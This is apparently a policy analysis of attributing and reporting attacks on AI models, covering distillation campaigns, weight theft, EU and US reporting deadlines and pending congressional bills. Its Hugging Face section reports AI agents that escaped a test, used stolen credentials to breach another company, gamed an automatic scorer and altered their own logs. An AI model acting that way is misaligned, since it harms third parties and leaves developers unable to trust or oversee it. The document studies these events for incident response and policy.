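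Considering motive helps investigators draw up a list of suspects. But almost any rival would benefit from a frontier developer's weights, so investigators who ask who benefits tend to confirm whatever they already believed.

Combining signals helps only if they could be wrong independently. A single reseller could produce a shared address, a shared payment card and synchronised requests, so these are not three independent pieces of evidence. A match between the records of two separate companies is much stronger evidence.

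### The Hugging Face breach

A match of that kind solved the Hugging Face case. The victim and the company whose models attacked it have both published long accounts, so readers can follow fairly closely who held which evidence.

After escaping from their test in July 2026, OpenAI's models didn't attack Hugging Face directly from OpenAI's network. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four outside services during the breach. The models relayed traffic through one account, used another for storage, and only read data in the other two.

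Hugging Face had a good record of what the attacker did. The company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff used some of the agents' logs, which they had recovered from the relay while stopping the intrusion.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not name the attacker. It wrote that it did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download. It had reported the incident to law enforcement. The disclosure was well judged because it was firm about the kind of cause and open about not knowing who the attacker was.

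OpenAI's side comes from OpenAI's technical report, which the company published in August. Together the accounts give the following sequence.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 13 | Is under attack, then detects and stops the intrusion | Doesn't know that its models are involved |
| 16 | Announces the breach; model unknown | Has no reason to connect the breach with its own tests |
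| 17 | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | Still doesn't know which model was responsible | A monitoring tool flags odd activity in the research network; staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found; has OpenAI's hostname and the same storage account in its own evidence | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files from the storage account and contacts Hugging Face |
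| 21 | Is already working with OpenAI on the investigation | Publicly identifies its own models |

Neither company could have traced the attack quickly on its own. Hugging Face had recorded thousands of actions but didn't know who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't know that the culprit on its own machines had a victim. Matching credentials were the first sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname (a machine's name on a network) and the storage account also matched, which made this much more likely. The two sets of records were separate, so it was very unlikely that all three details matched by chance.

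OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible owed a good deal to luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. The alert that prompted OpenAI's investigation concerned activity inside its own network that, according to its technical report, had played no part in the breach. If the agents had stopped their activity after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

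OpenAI had also seen earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual agent activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of hacking test. They had identified the right machine and source, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Nobody in June saw how serious the activity was, and a better tracing method wouldn't have fixed that.

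The relay shows how an innocent company can come under suspicion. It was an application that a customer had built on the cloud platform Modal and left open to the public. Early news reports described Modal as another victim whose systems the agents had entered. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Hugging Face then edited its account to make clear that the attack had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. An investigator who had only the relay's address might have wrongly suspected Modal, and then its customer.

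Even after OpenAI was identified, it was unclear whether one of its models had been meant for release. On 21 July the company described the more capable of the two models it named as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype that it had never planned to release. The dispute over the EU's AI Act showed that this difference can decide whether a company has to report.

The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. Hugging Face at first inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports a different conclusion from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI gave access to the agents' records. They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without doing the work, and broke into Hugging Face mainly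 to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could make those answers pass as genuine. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given what it could see, but the better evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI held.

METR and Redwood Research also found that the agents had put considerable effort into altering the records of their own actions. An investigator should therefore compare an AI agent's logs with records that the agent couldn't reach, as one would with a human intruder. The finding also strengthens the argument that the models had deceived their developer within the meaning of the US state laws, a question Arnold and Llerena left open in July. It isn't conclusive, because the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and it's debatable whether a scorer counts as a control.

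Schneier thinks the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. He is probably right, but that reaction would have been a mistake, because evidence that a company's model carried out an attack is not evidence that its government ordered it. Hugging Face's logs would have been no more useful for establishing whether a government was responsible if the company had been in Beijing.

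### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

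Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific company "with high confidence", a phrase it didn't define. It relied on matching network addresses, information attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The details differed from one company to the next:

- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic traced them to particular researchers.
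- Information attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The strongest evidence, if it is as Anthropic describes, is the traces that match the senior staff of a rival developer. A proxy can hide an address, but it's hard to see why unrelated customers would leave such traces. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic published descriptions and not the data. Anthropic has understandable reasons for withholding the data, which would expose individuals and teach other attackers what to avoid, but accepting its "high confidence" still means trusting a company with a commercial interest in the result.

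The purpose of the accounts is harder to prove. Many honest customers also switch to a new model the day after its release. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total, and a developer could produce that many just by comparing Claude with its own model. Anthropic's case against DeepSeek therefore depends on the content of the prompts, which asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against a set of criteria, as somebody producing training data would want. Some of MiniMax's traffic may have been unrelated to training, because the three US agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude to write and check its own software.

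Lying about who you are to open an account is also a separate wrong from distillation, which Anthropic itself calls a common and legitimate method when a developer applies it to its own models. Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as partly about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Proof of 24,000 false accounts would establish the fraud, but not how much training data the account holders obtained.

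TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had replied publicly to Anthropic or to journalists when it published its article. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, especially from companies that might face sanctions and whose lawyers would tell them to say nothing.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June to Qwen, the AI lab of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The letter blamed operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its lab, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. That wording does not necessarily mean the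 company directed them. Alibaba hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that the accusation came from anxiety about losing a technological lead and that the whole industry uses distillation.

American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, rejected the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them. The complaint about evidence has some merit, since the accusers have kept most of their evidence private. The timing argument is weaker, because a developer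 can start collecting a model's answers on the day it is released, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

The advisory of 8 September gave the accusations official backing. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, since at least late 2024. They added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a much weaker charge than ordering it. On the intelligence agencies' usual scale, "likely" would mean a probability of 55% to 80%.

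Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies may have got the period wrong and included one model by mistake. These mistakes are a reason not to assume that every line of an official attribution has been carefully checked, though they don't clear the companies.

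That same month, Anthropic extended its own accusations to seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News, lists Xiaomi and Zhipu among them. It puts one operation attributed to Alibaba at 151 million exchanges, about five times the June figure. The attackers also used stolen credit cards and access keys, so some accounts in Anthropic's records would have belonged to innocent customers.

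A count of exchanges can't show how much the copied answers contributed to a rival's model. The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. To measure it, somebody would have to examine what the Chinese developers trained their models on, and those records belong to the accused companies.

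## Reporting on time while the source is still unknown

About a week after Hugging Face stopped the attack, it learned whose models were responsible, and only because OpenAI contacted it. Several deadlines for reporting a theft of model weights are shorter than that, so a company usually has to write its first reports without knowing who was responsible. The practical order is to record when the company became aware of the incident, save the evidence, decide which laws apply, send a short initial report, and then correct that report as the facts change.

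### When a company becomes aware

Under NIS2, a company is aware of an incident once, after an initial assessment, it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets this definition and requires a timely assessment, so a company can't postpone the deadline by not investigating. It must start assessing when it receives a tip from a customer, a journalist or an authority, just as it must after an alarm on its own network.

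CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period starts when an entity reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* forbids CISA from requiring a report before those 72 hours end. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers seven days from when they know or reasonably believe that a reportable event has occurred. Among the state AI laws, California's period starts at discovery, while New York and Illinois use reasonable belief.

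These differences can matter within a single day. Suppose an alarm at 09:00 on 1 February had shown only an unusually large transfer, and staff worked out at 17:00 that it contained model weights. The 24 hours under NIS2 would probably start at 17:00. India's six hours start when the incident is noticed. If the developer had users in India and the authorities decided that the alarm counted as noticing the incident, the Indian deadline would have passed at 15:00, two hours before staff knew that the transfer contained model weights.

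The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives a company five days to report a cybersecurity breach. The starting point is odder here, because the five days run from when the company becomes aware of "the involvement of their model". The company must report even if it only suspects a reasonable likelihood that the model's involvement led to the breach. The drafters evidently had in mind a model that does something, but their definition of exfiltration also covers copying by "an unauthorised actor". For a theft, the sensible starting point is when the company learns that the weights were among the files taken. If it found an intruder on Monday but discovered the loss of the weights on Wednesday, it would have until the following Monday to report.

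None of these definitions requires the company to know who the attacker was. It can be certain that someone copied a file without knowing who did, so it would be a mistake to wait for a suspect before acknowledging a "reasonable belief."

### Saving the evidence and choosing the laws

Wiping and rebuilding the affected machines to lock an intruder out quickly can destroy the only record of what happened. Before wiping them, the company should copy the logs somewhere that the compromised accounts can't reach, and ask its hosting, payment and login providers to keep theirs, since many delete old records on a schedule.

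The code requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years. CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA would require two years, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. Keeping all records for five years is simpler than sorting them by which rule applies.

The company then checks the triggers described earlier and records its decision under each law, with the time and the reason. It includes the laws it decides don't apply, because a later injury or the discovery of stolen personal data could change that decision. It also helps to base every report on the same sheet of agreed facts. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for other authorities that have already received a report. A regulator who sees that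 field filled in may well compare the reports.

### What the forms require about the attacker

In the NIS2 early warning, due within 24 hours, the only thing a company has to say about the source is whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. Explanatory text in the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* limits the rest of the warning to the information needed to make the authorities aware of the incident and to let the company ask for help. This help is a good reason to file early, since the national response team should reply within 24 hours where possible and, if the incident looks criminal, must explain how to report it to the police.

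CIRCIA's proposed form goes further by requiring the company to identify whoever it reasonably believes is responsible. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would also require any available contact details for that actor, and a description of any unauthorised access, whether or not the company had attributed the intrusion. The 72 hours would therefore start once the company reasonably believed the theft had happened, and it could leave the field for the actor blank if it had no reasonable belief about who was responsible.

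The AI Incident Reporting Act would set a lower bar for naming an attacker. Its reports must include any "known or suspected threat actor", to the extent known at the time, and a low-confidence suspicion would seem to be enough. Unless the form also has a field for confidence, this rule is worse than CIRCIA's for the first week, when suspicions are least reliable.

| Report | Information about the attacker | How long it can stay open |
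|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act; later, the likely type of threat or root cause | Likely cause due in the final report, a month after the 72-hour notification; later if the incident is still going on |
| EU code of practice | No separate item; a suspect could appear in the chain of events | Root cause due within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Draft EU form for high-risk systems | "Likely causality", as part of the description | Until the final report; the company gives an expected date for its next one |
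| CIRCIA (proposed) | Identity and contact details of anyone reasonably believed responsible | No fixed limit, but the company must report substantial new information promptly |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Any known or suspected threat actor | No fixed limit, but the company must add material information as it becomes available |

To leave a field open, a company states that the answer is unknown. It can also finish reporting without recovering stolen weights, because under the code an incident is "resolved" once the company has taken corrective measures, repairing the harm "if possible".

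CISA's voluntary form, which it revised in November 2026, makes it easier to report an attack without a suspect. Mascellino notes that the form's questions about observed activity now use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' behaviour. A company can usually describe how an attacker got in well before it knows who the attacker is.

Companies have complained that 72 hours is too short to gather everything CISA wants to know. Fein and colleagues report that CISA responded at its June 2026 public meetings by pointing to supplemental reports, which let companies add what they didn't know at first. CIRCIA requires companies to keep updating their reports until they tell CISA that they have fully resolved the incident. In the European Union, the DORA reporting template also lets financial firms covered by the law reclassify a major incident as non-major.

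### When several companies each see part of the attack

Suppose the developer kept its weights in a cloud company's storage. The cloud company might see a huge transfer to unfamiliar addresses without knowing what the files were. The developer would know what the files were worth but couldn't inspect the cloud company's network. A bank using the model over the internet would probably notice nothing.

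Each company reports the effects on itself. The developer would report under NIS2 because it lost trade secrets, and the cause of that loss doesn't matter. But the cause can matter for the cloud company. Under the European Commission's regulation, it must report if a "suspectedly malicious action" has compromised the confidentiality of data related to its service, however few customers this affects. The word "suspectedly" means that the company doesn't need proof. If it suspects an accident, this part of the regulation applies only when the compromise affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.

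The developer may have to inform its own customers too. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies, where appropriate, to tell customers about significant incidents likely to disrupt their service. Companies must also tell customers who may be exposed to a significant threat how to respond. A theft of weights alone would rarely require such a notice, but a theft of access keys would, because customers can replace the keys.

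Supplier contracts have to cover most of the rest. A clause requiring prompt notice should include suspected incidents, since a supplier that must report only "confirmed" breaches can spend weeks confirming one. A 12-hour limit would be reasonable when the developer may have only 24 hours to report. Those 24 hours usually wouldn't start until the supplier told the developer, so a slow supplier wouldn't necessarily make the developer late, but the warning would be much less useful.

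A good notice gives the time of the suspicious activity with its time zone, the accounts and addresses involved, the data the intruder reached, and how certain the sender is of each. It should also state whether the sender has contacted an authority and whether it is preserving its logs. Under the code, signatories must also help customers and companies that build on their models to report serious incidents, either to the signatory or directly to the authorities.

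CIRCIA also allows a victim to have a law firm, insurer or incident-response company submit the report, but the victim remains responsible for it. Under the proposed rule, the third party would have to confirm that the victim had expressly authorised it to file.

### When a report can wait

The legal grounds for delay mostly apply to public disclosure, because a stock-market filing might warn the thief while a confidential report to an authority doesn't. The US Attorney General can therefore postpone an SEC filing, at first for up to 30 days, though the company's deadline keeps running while it waits for a decision. California's data-breach law lets a company delay notifying individuals if the police decide that the notices would impede a criminal investigation.

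NIS2's reporting article has no such exception for the early warning, and the AI Incident Reporting Act has none for its seven-day report. The code's deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase it doesn't define. A police request for secrecy might qualify, but it would be safer to send the AI Office a short report on time and mention the request. The company doesn't fully control publicity either, because under NIS2 the authorities can, after consulting the company, inform the public about an incident or make the company do so.

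### The risk of naming the wrong attacker

If an incident report names a suspected attacker, that name can spread quickly through the government. Under the U.S. Code, CISA must make the information in an incident report available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. Another part of the Code allows the government to use the information to investigate and prosecute the crime. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report that shows an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. If that report wrongly blamed a foreign group, a correction a few days later might not reach everyone who had heard the accusation. Investigators could also be searching other companies for the wrong group's tools while the real thief deleted evidence.

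CIRCIA protects the reporting company from lawsuits over submitting a report that complies with the law, but the U.S. Code limits this protection to litigation "solely based on" the submission. A person wrongly named in a report to CISA would therefore have trouble suing over the report, but could sue over a press release that repeated the accusation.

Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. Failing to notify is a serious infringement, however, and so is supplying "false or grossly inaccurate information". For the directive's more important class of companies, national law must allow maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company is therefore no safer staying silent than guessing badly. If it reports a suspicion and labels it as low-confidence, the statement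 is still honest even if the suspicion proves wrong, but "A foreign government attacked us" would be hard to defend if the only evidence were one server address.

### The invented theft, day by day

The calendar below assumes that the developer counts as a cloud provider under NIS2, has signed the code's Safety and Security chapter, and decides on Wednesday 3 February that the theft is material to investors. It also assumes that the developer knew at 09:00 on Monday that the copied files were weights, so the NIS2 deadlines start then. The developer sends its NIS2 reports to the country where it has its main EU establishment or, if it has no EU establishment, to the country where its appointed EU representative is based.

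| Date in 2027 | Report | What the developer can truthfully write about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 February | Voluntary notice to the police and the White House task force; India by 15:00 only if it serves users there | Someone used a contractor's credentials; identity unknown |
| Tue 2 February, 09:00 | NIS2 early warning | Malicious act suspected: yes |
| Thu 4 February, 09:00 | NIS2 incident notification | Traffic passed through three rented servers, whose addresses are attached; user of the credentials unknown |
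| Thu 4 February, 09:00 | **Not triggered:** CIRCIA, probably not in force | Actor field would be blank |
| Sat 6 February | Initial report under the code | Known chain of events; root cause not yet established |
| Mon 8 February | **Not triggered:** AI Incident Reporting Act, still a bill | Would have to name the foreign group as a suspect |
| Tue 9 February | SEC filing | An unauthorised party copied the weights |
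| Wed 10 February (day 10) | Corrections where needed | Evidence now points to a former contractor |
| Thu 4 March | NIS2 final report | Likely root cause, including how the credentials came to be usable |
| Sat 6 March | Update under the code | Revised chain of events and any findings on cause |
| Fri 14 May | Final report under the code, if the developer resolves the incident on 15 March | Full root-cause analysis |

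If the developer has kept to this wording, it has little to correct on day 10. Its answer on the NIS2 form is still right, because a former contractor who copies the weights is also acting unlawfully. The server addresses and the account haven't changed. The developer can include the new suspicion in its next report under the code. Under NIS2, the suspicion can wait for the final report unless the authorities ask for an update sooner.

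If the developer had mentioned the foreign group to anyone, it should write to each recipient on 10 February to withdraw the earlier suspicion and explain what changed. If it had told investors in a filing that a foreign group was responsible, it would probably need to amend the filing. If CIRCIA were in force, the developer would also have to send CISA a prompt supplement. Once it reasonably believed that the contractor was responsible, it would have to include any contact details for the contractor in its personnel files.

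The correction shouldn't be overconfident either, because somebody may have stolen the contractor's password, or the contractor may have sold the weights to the same foreign group. The developer should give the contractor's name to the police and to any authority whose form requires it, but keep it out of public statements. If the credentials were the former contractor's own, the developer also has to find out why they still worked. The final report should include the explanation, even if it is embarrassing, because the authorities need it to understand the root cause.

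The state AI laws, US data-breach laws and DORA are not on the calendar because the theft doesn't trigger them. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply either, nor do China's rules unless the developer operates there. Whether the GDPR applies is the least certain. If the developer found that a thief could extract personal data from the weights, it might have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, and the authority could argue that the 72 hours began on 1 February.

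## Choosing how serious an attack must be before it is reported

In the hypothetical theft, the developer reports to European authorities and to investors but to none of the three American states with frontier AI laws, because those laws require a stolen model to be reported only after somebody is hurt. A lower threshold would give the authorities earlier warning but also more reports about events that turn out not to matter. The bills that members of Congress introduced in the summer of 2026 would handle this tradeoff in very different ways.

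### Five possible thresholds

Choosing a reporting threshold mostly means deciding which stage an attack must reach before it is reported. An attack on model weights tends to go through several stages: someone gets a password, enters the storage system, opens the weights, copies them and, perhaps months later, uses the copy to hurt people.

| A report is due after | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
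| Completed harm | Injury or damage that somebody has linked to the attack | Thefts that haven't hurt anyone yet, and harm that nobody traces to the stolen copy |
| Confirmed theft of weights | The copying itself, even if the thief never runs the model | Tampering, and break-ins where the logs can't show whether a copy left |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Copying, tampering, and an intruder who only looked | Attacks that fail earlier, and misuse of the model that never touches the weights |
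| Credible attempt | Capable attackers whom the company stopped in time | Dangerous mistakes that no attacker exploited |
| Near miss | Events that only luck kept from becoming incidents | Whatever the company never notices |

A rule that waits for completed harm produces few reports and hardly any false alarms. The reports also come too late to warn anyone.

Requiring companies to report confirmed thefts would close the most obvious gap, but whether a company can confirm a theft depends on its records. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights and deletes the logs. A developer that kept a second set of logs elsewhere can prove the theft and has to report it, while one with poor logs can't prove it and doesn't have to. A drafter who chooses this threshold should at least add a "reasonable belief" standard, so that poor record-keeping doesn't excuse a developer from reporting.

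If unauthorised access is enough to require a report, nobody has to show that a copy was taken. But this rule would also cover trivial access, such as an engineer opening the wrong folder. California's data-breach law deals with the same problem for personal data by exempting employees who acquire it in good faith for their employer's purposes, and an AI law could include a similar exception.

Whether an attempted attack must be reported depends almost entirely on what counts as "credible". Automated software tries passwords on every large company's systems all day, and governments don't want reports of that. They do need to know about an intruder who logged in with a working administrator's password and was a minute from reaching the weights when an alarm went off, because the same person may attack a rival company next week. If only successful attacks must be reported, governments learn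 about attackers mainly from the companies with the worst defences.

A near miss can happen without an attacker. Suppose a developer finds that its model's weights sat for a week in a folder that anyone on the internet could open, and sees from its logs that nobody did. Other developers using the same storage service would still want to know how the weights were exposed.

### What the bills in Congress would require

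The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses the states' four categories of critical safety incident but drops the injury condition from two of them. It would cover any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changing or copying them, and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

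If this bill had been law and its reporting channel open, the invented theft would have had to be reported by 09:00 on Thursday 4 February. The report would only have needed to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, plus anything the Commerce Department added by regulation.

The bill does not cover attempts or near misses, so a developer would not have to report an intruder who was stopped just before reaching the weights. Read literally, however, the bill would require a report within 72 hours if an engineer opened the wrong folder. A clause on attempts and a good-faith exception would fix both problems in a few lines.

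Both kinds of event appear in the AI Incident Reporting Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that would give developers seven days to report. It covers unauthorised access to weights, theft, and attempted theft that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining" them. The provision is badly drafted. The bill gives "obtaining" no object, and it is unclear whether the "credible prospect" condition limits only attempts or also the unauthorised access mentioned just before. If it limits both, developers would not have to report the engineer in the wrong folder, which would be a good result, though an unintended one. The Secretary of Commerce could settle the point in regulations.

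The developer would judge for itself whether an attempt was credible, so one that wanted to avoid reporting could dismiss nearly every attempt as hopeless. The bill provides a reasonable check by letting the Secretary demand the company's records and impose a penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence. If the logs showed that an intruder had an administrator's password, the company would struggle to defend an internal memo calling the attack hopeless.

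The bill's near-miss clause covers an event that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but was prevented "only because of circumstances unrelated to" the developer's safeguards. Its examples of such circumstances are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of ability or intent to do harm, and "other fortuity". The folder left open to the internet would probably qualify, but an attack that the firewall blocked would not, because the safeguard worked.

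This is a sensible threshold, though the word "only" is open to dispute because safeguards and luck usually both play a part. The clause also requires a showing of serious risk, which the bill doesn't require for a completed theft. Suppose an alarm interrupts a thief halfway through the copying. This isn't a near miss, because the company's own safeguard worked, but the attempt still had a credible prospect of success.

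Three of the bill's other categories cover what a model can do, rather than attacks on it. A developer would have to report that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction, or that it had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research in ways that might endanger security. After the Hugging Face breach, it is hard to see how a leading developer could deny that its models can help with serious cyberattacks. These reports would give officials more to read, but would also help them judge how serious a later theft was, because they would already know what the stolen model could do.

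Seven days is a long time to wait for a report that a model has been stolen. The bill partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. That description fits the theft of a frontier model by unknown people fairly well.

The broadest definition, which carries no duty to report, is in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill defines an AI security incident as an event that "materially increases" either the risk that unauthorised people will extract information about how an AI system behaves, or someone's ability to manipulate the system in a way that undermines the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or a neighbouring one. An event can therefore qualify even if no attack succeeds and nobody is harmed.

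Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could report confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST, with no deadline. NIST would match reports of the same incident and publish anonymised entries in a database.

The definition fits a theft of weights awkwardly, because one has to argue that a thief who can study a copy in private will find it easier to manipulate the original. That is true, but it is hardly the main reason to worry. The words "materially increases" are also vague, and the bill would have NIST publish examples of what they mean. Vagueness does little harm in a voluntary scheme, where nobody is fined for guessing wrong, but it would be a serious defect in a compulsory one, as the dispute over the Hugging Face breach and the states' "materially increased" risk has shown.

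The bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model 21 days before release, or face a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. Since he was willing to make that mandatory, he seems to have left incident reports voluntary deliberately.

### Where the bills stand

No mandatory federal reporting scheme was in force at the start of December 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the aim was to give the United States a formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

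The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee in July and has sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Kelley reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take it up in September and add language prompted by the Hugging Face breach (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Warner introduced the Senate bill on 21 July with no cosponsors (American Institute of Physics, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). That bill is with the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026).

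In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that agencies weren't enforcing existing laws.

Congress has little time, because bills it hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. By the date of the hypothetical theft, sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill still in committee.

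A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve forensic records, including model weights. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* presents reporting as one part of a plan that would also let regulators slow down or shut off a dangerous model.

### Attacks that never reach the weights

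Both House bills were drafted with the theft of model weights in mind, so it is harder to tell how their wording applies to other kinds of attack. The table gives the most likely answer for each kind.

| Attack | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Senate bill (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | No | Only if the Secretary adds it | Yes |
| Poisoned data that has changed a model | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
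| Stolen customer key | No | Only if it offers a credible route to the weights | Sometimes |
| User gets past a model's safeguards | No | Possibly, as a near miss | Yes, if the effect is material |
| Outsider uses an unreleased model | Probably not | Possibly, as a near miss | Probably |

**Distillation.** *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a White House official's allegation that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Even if the allegation is true, Anthropic would not have to report it under the FRONTIER Act, because Moonshot would have collected the model's answers without accessing its weights.

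The AI Incident Reporting Act defines weights a little more widely, to include "other internal artifacts" sufficient to reproduce a model. This probably doesn't cover distillation, because answers sent to customers aren't internal, even if several million of them are enough to reproduce a model in substance. The Secretary would have to add distillation by regulation.

Congress has so far approached distillation through proposals for voluntary standards and information sharing. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed in October. NIST would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among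 developers of open models. Johnson mentions no duty to report. A July bill, described in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), would make it easier for companies to share information about such threats with one another.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is further along. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43-0 after a session on 22 April. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify, publicise and punish foreign distillers. Most of the evidence the department would need is in the model providers' logs, so it seems natural to pair the bill with some kind of reporting. But Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, warns that the bill needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate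 research. A university that sends 100,000 similar prompts to compare models can look much like a small distillation campaign.

A 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't suit distillation well, because a campaign can run for months through thousands of accounts and has no obvious moment of discovery. A threshold based on the number of exchanges doesn't work well either. If it were one million, the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns that Anthropic described in February would have been reportable, but DeepSeek's would not, even though its prompts included some of the clearest requests for training data.

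A periodic summary would work better. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to send one, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A drafter could add a page on suspected distillation that gives the rough size of each campaign and the abilities it targeted. The page wouldn't need to name customers, which would partly address Maldonado's concern.

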